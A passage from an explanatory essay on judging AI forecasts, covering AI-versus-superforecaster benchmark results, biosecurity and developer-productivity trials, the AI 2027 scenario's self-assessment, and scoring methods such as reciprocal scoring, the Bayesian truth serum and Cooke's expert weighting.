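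The main objection is that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions since then. The Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. This objection is reasonable, since teams were more accurate in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, but Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

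AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, forecasters see the market's price, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, tested whether anyone had improved on the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

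On the benchmark's scale, where higher is better, copying the market price would score about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Both saw the price, and Cassi's system seems to improve on it by about as much as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' score is again the less reliable one, because it rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

AI still trailed human forecasters in a different comparison, which used new questions and up-to-date human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus scored higher than the bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of those gaps could have been chance. The professionals also remained ahead of individual bots on Metaculus's more recent leaderboard.

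The LEAP question was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on this benchmark, and rough equality doesn't clearly settle that. If AI does beat their score in 2026 or 2027, all three medians will have been too late, though the superforecasters' will have been the closest. A single outcome like this would be only mild evidence against them.

An early AI win on ForecastBench might also mean less than it seems, because a benchmark result is easier for AI to achieve than better judgment about wars or elections. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the reasons panelists gave for when they expected AI to win on the benchmark. Some expected an early win because many questions reward access to data. Another pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

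### When a condition turns out to be true already

In the cases described so far, people predicted AI's progress directly. In a 2025 study of biological risks, forecasters also estimated how much a particular AI advance would change the risk, and that advance came within months.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then estimated the chance again, assuming that tests in early 2026 would show certain AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

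*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median participant didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test until after 2030. But when the researchers gave the test to five teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

What should an expert who gave 0.3% and 1.5% say now? The law of total probability shows what she must have believed. Let $p$ be the chance she gave to AI passing the test by early 2026, and $x$ her estimate of the risk if it didn't:

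$$0.3\% = p \times 1.5\% + (1-p)\,x.$$

If $x$ was 0.2%, then $p$ was about 8%. Even if she saw no risk without the advance, $p$ can't have been more than 20%. Her 0.3% was low mainly because she thought AI probably wouldn't pass the test so soon. Now that it has, she should drop the futures in which it didn't, which leaves 1.5%. Averaging 0.3% and 1.5% would be a mistake, because it would give weight to futures she knows won't happen.

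She can answer something other than 1.5% if she has learned more than the fact that AI passed, such as that AI companies have added better safeguards since her original forecast. In another of the study's scenarios, AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if AI companies prevent misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

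She may also decide that her 1.5% was wrong. If she didn't expect this ability until the 2030s, she may have pictured it in a much more powerful AI than o3, and may now think that passing the test matters less than she had assumed. That is legitimate, but she should then also lower her estimates for other tests of the same kind. She can't keep both the 1.5% and the 0.3% just because nothing terrible has happened yet, since even at 1.5% a year she should expect a year to pass without such an epidemic.

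A later survey suggests that the typical estimate did not rise to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists who answered after o3 had passed the test. Their median probability of a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. This is a reason not to treat 1.5% as the experts' current view. We can't conclude that people ignored their own conditional forecasts, because the panels had different members and the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

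### Novices in a laboratory

The later panel also had to forecast the result of an experiment, and this time people expected too much from AI. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI chatbots from mid-2025. Before the results were known, panelists forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks:

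| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The percentages come from only about five successes without AI and four with it. If the true rate without AI was 12%, as the panel forecast, five or fewer successes would happen about one time in ten. Luck can't plausibly explain the error for the AI group, though, because even if the true rate was 16%, as the superforecasters forecast, four or fewer successes would happen less than 1% of the time.

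The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Virologists know the work best and may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups are noisy.

AI may have helped in ways that the main result doesn't show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the experiment, found that novices with AI were probably more likely to get through the intermediate steps. It estimates that AI raised success on a typical task by about 40%, though the data are also compatible with no benefit. Forecasters who expected AI to help were probably right about the direction of the effect but wrong about how often a beginner using it would complete all three tasks.

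Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The virology test supports a higher estimate and the laboratory experiment a lower one, because AI could answer hard questions about experiments earlier than experts expected, but in mid-2025 it helped beginners carry them out much less than experts expected.

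### Software developers

METR found a similar gap between forecasts and results in a trial it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. Economists and AI experts forecast how AI would change the time a task took, and the developers gave their own estimates before and after the work:

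| Who | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less |
| AI experts | 38% less |
| Developers, before | 24% less |
| Developers, after | 20% less |
| *Measured* | *19% more* |

The developers' second estimate is the most surprising because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had made them faster, when it had made them slower. Forecasters who rely on programmers' reports of their own productivity will repeat this error.

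The trial covered only one kind of developer and the tools of early 2025. METR's later follow-up found that developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The economists' original forecast of 39% less time means working about 1.6 times as fast. They may have been right about the direction of change but too early. Even so, their forecast was for the original trial, and they predicted a speedup where the trial found a slowdown.

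### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research. In August 2026 its authors estimated that real progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. At 75% of the scenario's speed, a development it places one year after publication would take 16 months.

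They thought the scenario's account of automated coding in early 2026 was very close. Their largest error was about AI's prominence in public opinion, which the participants in the AI Digest survey overestimated. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

They deserve credit for checking, but the 70 to 90% figure is rough. They chose the measures themselves and left out some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. This made progress since then look slower, though part of the error was in the starting point.

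A scenario also describes one path in detail rather than giving a probability forecast, and its authors can think that path plausible while expecting the events to come later. Eli Lifland, one of them, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, although the group's statistical model gave December 2028. He had added time for problems the model might have missed, and by August 2026 he thought his later date looked more accurate.

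## Indirect tests for forecasts that cannot yet be scored

The AI Futures Project could check much of its AI 2027 scenario after sixteen months, but nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050 or 2100. Researchers have therefore developed tests that don't need the outcome. Some compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. Others use the forecaster's answers to related questions, how she has changed her mind, or her record on questions that researchers can already answer.

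### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and each person's prize depends on how close her answer is to the other team's median. The organizers can pay as soon as both teams have answered, which removes the incentive to answer 0% on human extinction simply because nobody could collect a prize after it happened.

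If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and well informed, her best guess of that team's median forecast is her best guess of the truth. But forecasters can also win by agreeing on a less careful answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the modeling, only 500 million is stable.

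That solution assumes that people who work hard on a question expect each other to reach the same answer. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters debated for months and still differed about eightfold on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. On a question like that, a forecaster can't simply assume that careful people on the other team will agree with her.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities such as the oil price and the number of Covid cases in India about four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three kinds of prize. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, whom they paid for accuracy. The table shows median errors on a standardized scale, where lower is better:

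| What the prize depended on | Error of the middle forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| *Superforecasters* | *−0.87* | *−0.82* |

For the middle forecast, predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as predicting the outcome, but it worked slightly less well for the full range. Both methods clearly did better than a lottery.

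Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this experiment didn't test the method as proposed. Participants predicted the forecasts of a separate elite panel instead of a team like their own, and they may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The panel also had an incentive to be accurate, since its members were competing for prizes on questions that resolved within weeks. Two teams predicting each other's forecasts for 2100 would not have that incentive, because the outcomes won't be known for decades.

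The second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. In August 2020 they forecast US Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies would change the totals if the government adopted them immediately. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning large gatherings, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy.

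Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So forecasters can agree on which policies are best and still badly underestimate the size of the problem.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Reciprocal scoring encourages this when a forecaster knows something the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues think large teams solve the problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But perhaps nobody on the other team could find unpublished results from inside an AI company.

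#### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for her opinion and for the share of people who will give each answer. An answer earns

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}\right),$$

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People can earn more by predicting the shares accurately.

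An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected. Someone who holds an opinion has slightly more reason than others to think it is common, because she knows of at least one person who holds it. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people share her view, so she can expect her honest answer to score best.

Suppose researchers ask a large panel whether AGI is more likely than not by 2050. Everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of the panel believes this, and before considering their own opinions they think these cases equally likely. A believer should then give the 60% case a 75% chance, and a doubter should give it 33%. If the others answer honestly, the scores are:

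| Answer | If 60% believe it | If 20% believe it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "No" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

Both the believer and the doubter do best by answering truthfully. The believer expects to earn 0.11 by saying yes and lose 0.19 by saying no, while the doubter expects to lose 0.28 by saying yes and earn 0.05 by saying no.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalized claims to recognize these, and people paid according to their scores made fewer such claims.

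That is good evidence about honesty, but an honest forecaster can still be wrong about AGI, and none of the scores in the table depend on whether AGI arrives. A related method tries to find the right answer by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that, unlike prediction markets, this method never requires the organizers to learn the truth. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that it's Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong, so "no" turns out to be more popular than the group predicted. The method can correct a mistaken majority only if some people know better, and with AGI, people on both sides may think they do.

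#### Markets that settle themselves

A normal prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses the last trader's forecast in place of the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a new probability. The market has a small chance of closing after each forecast. When it closes, it pays traders for moving the forecast towards the final one, except for the last few, who get a flat fee.

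If a trader moves the forecast from $q$ to $q'$ and the final forecast is $r$, her score is

$$r \ln\frac{q'}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}.$$

Someone who raises the market's probability from 20% to 30% gains 0.08 if the market closes at 40% and loses 0.05 if it closes at 15%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody gains anything, so repeating it scores lower than making an honest forecast.

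The last trader has seen every earlier forecast, so she has the most information. An early trader might want to mislead her, but if enough people with independent information trade in between, their forecasts outweigh the false signal. This is why the last few traders get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all traders are perfectly rational, share the same prior beliefs and have information that is independent of the other traders' information, given the true outcome.

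*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design promising but questions these assumptions and two others, that traders don't care what happens and that their predictions don't affect it. Staff of AI companies and campaigners for AI regulation do care what probability of catastrophe is published. The last trader is also extremely powerful, because her forecast determines everyone's pay. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting people submit evidence for or against each possible answer and settling the market on that evidence. Someone still has to judge the evidence, and the usual guarantees of honesty don't apply well if the judges can also trade.

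#### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose the available evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by 2040, but every expert has overlooked part of it and says 2%. Everyone knows that the others will say 2%. Reciprocal scoring gives them all perfect scores. A self-resolving market that starts at 2% stays there. Under the truth serum, no answer is surprisingly common, because everyone predicted the consensus correctly. If one person notices the missing evidence and can't convince the others, she still gets the best reciprocal score by continuing to say 2%.

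Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak, and most are so complicated that people can't tell how to earn more. In one encouraging study from his review, Atanasov and colleagues found that people forecast unlikely events about as accurately when they were scored against a combination of others' forecasts as when they were scored against outcomes.

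In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues defend reciprocal scoring but call it only a "silver standard" and recommend using it alongside questions with objective answers. They would ask forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's median forecast, so that they get some feedback within days. Forecasters can learn from that feedback what other forecasters believe, but not whether those beliefs are right.

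### Checking answers for consistency

Forecasts that contradict each other must include at least one mistake, whatever happens. AGI can't be less likely to arrive by 2050 than by 2040, because if it arrives by 2040, it has also arrived by 2050. Conditional forecasts must also average to the unconditional one, weighted by how likely each condition is.

Inconsistent forecasts also cost accuracy. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050. The smallest change that makes her consistent is to answer 25% to both. Here are her average Brier scores before and after the change:

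| When AGI arrives | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0.565 | 0.563 |
| 2041 to 2050 | 0.365 | 0.313 |
| After 2050 or never | 0.065 | 0.063 |

The correction improves her score in every case. More generally, for any inconsistent set of probabilities, there is a consistent set with a better Brier score whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) used this idea to combine conflicting or incomplete forecasts from many people by finding the consistent set closest to all of them.

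The theorem is about correcting one person's answers, so it doesn't show that consistent people are more accurate than inconsistent ones. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) came closer to testing this, using nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people whose answers were more consistent made the combined forecast more accurate. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) found improvements of up to 30% over a simple average when they combined this kind of weighting with corrections to each person's answers.

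These gains come mostly from questions that people could answer with knowledge and care, both of which consistency may partly measure. It is unclear whether the gains would extend to forecasts decades ahead. People can also easily be consistent without knowing anything about the subject. If one person gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 2% by 2040 and 3% by 2050, and another gives 90%, 95% and 97%, both pass. Someone who sees all three dates on one page can also make her answers fit together just by looking at the numbers, so the check is more informative if researchers ask the questions separately.

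Consistency checks are therefore better at finding bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. For example, AI researchers predicted a 17-year wait for HLMI in one question format and a 34-year wait in the other. These can't both be what researchers believe, and we can tell that before HLMI arrives.

### How forecasts should change

A forecaster who expects to change her mind in a particular direction should do so now. Suppose she gives an event a 10% chance. Next month she will see some test results, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will lower her forecast to 5% and a 40% chance that they will raise it to 25%. Her expected forecast next month is

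$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 13\%,$$

so she should already say 13%. This is the law of total probability again, applied to what she will learn.

At 13%, she still thinks that her forecast will probably fall. The rule only requires the possible falls and rises to balance when each is weighted by its size and probability. A long series of small changes in one direction can therefore be reasonable if there was always a small chance of a big change in the other.

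#### Changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same principle into a test of how much people change their forecasts. They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster who starts at $p_0$ and has reached $p_T$, the two are equal on average:

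$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\big[p_T(1-p_T)\big].$$

One of their examples is the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, $0.25 \times 0.75$.

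A forecaster who keeps moving between 40% and 60% without becoming more certain shows too much movement, which can happen if she overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before. A forecaster who becomes very sure with hardly any movement shows too little, perhaps because she interprets everything as support for her first impression.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 events from the same geopolitical forecasting research as the Good Judgment Project's calibration results. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in the forecasters' uncertainty justified. Forecasters who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

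The test works before the outcome is known, so researchers could apply it to forecasts of AGI by 2050, but it needs many forecasts. If a single person starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can prove irrationality with 95% confidence only if her total movement is at least 2.07. If she moves back and forth by 20 points, each change adds 0.04, so she would need 52 changes. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31, which would still require 33 changes. A bad forecast can also pass the test, because a person who learns nothing and never changes her forecast has no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

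#### Dates that keep moving

The same reasoning may not apply to the year in which people expect AGI. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2060, then to 2047 and 2042. Even if the next survey will probably give an earlier year again, it may not follow that researchers should give an earlier year now.

Not necessarily, because the rule is about probabilities and doesn't hold for median dates. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance each year, as in the earlier example, always has a median about 20 years away. She is therefore 96.6% sure that next year her date will be a year later, yet her probabilities still obey the rule. In 2026 she gives AGI by 2046 a 50% chance. A year later, this will have risen to 100% if AGI has arrived and fallen to about 48.2% if it hasn't, and

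$$0.034 \times 100\% + 0.966 \times 48.2\% \approx 50\%.$$

Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of average forecasts can't be tested by its movement alone either, because a rational person's forecasts could follow any pattern, depending on how wide a range of outcomes she considers. To test a series of dates, researchers should instead record the probability for a fixed year, such as 2050, in every survey.

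Four surveys would be too few even if they all asked about the same year. They give only three changes, and if each were equally likely to be up or down, all three would go in the same direction one time in four.

A group's average forecast can also move in one direction for several years even if every member is rational. Suppose some news justifies moving a date from 2060 to 2044, and between surveys, half of the people who haven't yet noticed the news learn of it and update. The average will go from 2060 to 2052, 2048 and then 2046, even though nobody changes their mind more than once. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found this kind of slow adjustment in professional forecasts of inflation. If it also happens among AI researchers, a reader can expect the survey's date to move further in the same direction. That predictability would be a flaw in the group's average and wouldn't show that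 any one researcher is poorly calibrated.

Metaculus's dates for general AI moved later during 2025 and 2026. That doesn't contradict the surveys, since researchers answered the latest one in December 2024 and Metaculus uses different definitions and forecasters. We should also expect the dates to move somewhat later when a year passes without general AI. In the constant-risk example, the median moves one year later for each year that passes. A larger move would suggest that forecasters had learned something discouraging or had been too optimistic before, but the dates alone can't show which. Neither Metaculus's run of later dates nor the surveys' run of earlier ones is long enough to show much about whether its forecasters had been too optimistic or the researchers too cautious.

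### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts before using their forecasts. Along with the questions of interest, researchers ask each expert roughly ten "seed" questions from the same field. The researchers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Researchers have used it for risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

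For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit these percentages at least as badly as this one did. Researchers multiply it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are to get the expert's weight, but usually give no weight to experts whose calibration is too poor. They then average the experts' distributions using these weights.

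Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's 90% ranges contained the truth four times out of ten, which is typical of people in laboratory experiments. Yet expert A gets over 400 times as much weight as B before the researchers consider how narrow the ranges are. Giving narrower ranges could reduce that gap only a little for B.

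Many real experts resemble B. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts and found that 227 of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. They also computed the weights from some of the seed questions and tested the weighted forecasts on the others. The weighted forecasts beat a simple average of all the experts' forecasts in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would happen less than one time in a thousand.

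An earlier check by Robert Clemen (2008) was less favorable. He left out one seed question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies. A result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke's supporters rightly reply that this procedure is unfair to the method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the prediction for that same question. The larger set of studies makes it likely that the weights do help on questions similar to the seeds.

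Similar seed questions are hard to find for AGI. Researchers could use next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenues, but the XPT has so far found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about extinction, and nobody can yet check whether people who forecast the short range accurately also forecast the long range accurately. The choice of seed questions could also decide the result. In the XPT, questions about AI benchmarks would have favored the experts, while questions about hydrogen and carbon capture would have favored the superforecasters. With weights that favor accurate forecasters as strongly as Cooke's do, the combined estimate of extinction risk from AI could end up near the experts' 3% or near the superforecasters' 0.38%.

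The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent. If ten questions all depend on the speed of AI progress, all ten answers could fall outside a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges in one year out of ten, and the method would then give her no weight. Seed questions from several decades would reduce this problem. The best ones would be long-range forecasts that the same experts made ten or twenty years ago, but few AI experts wrote down probabilities then.
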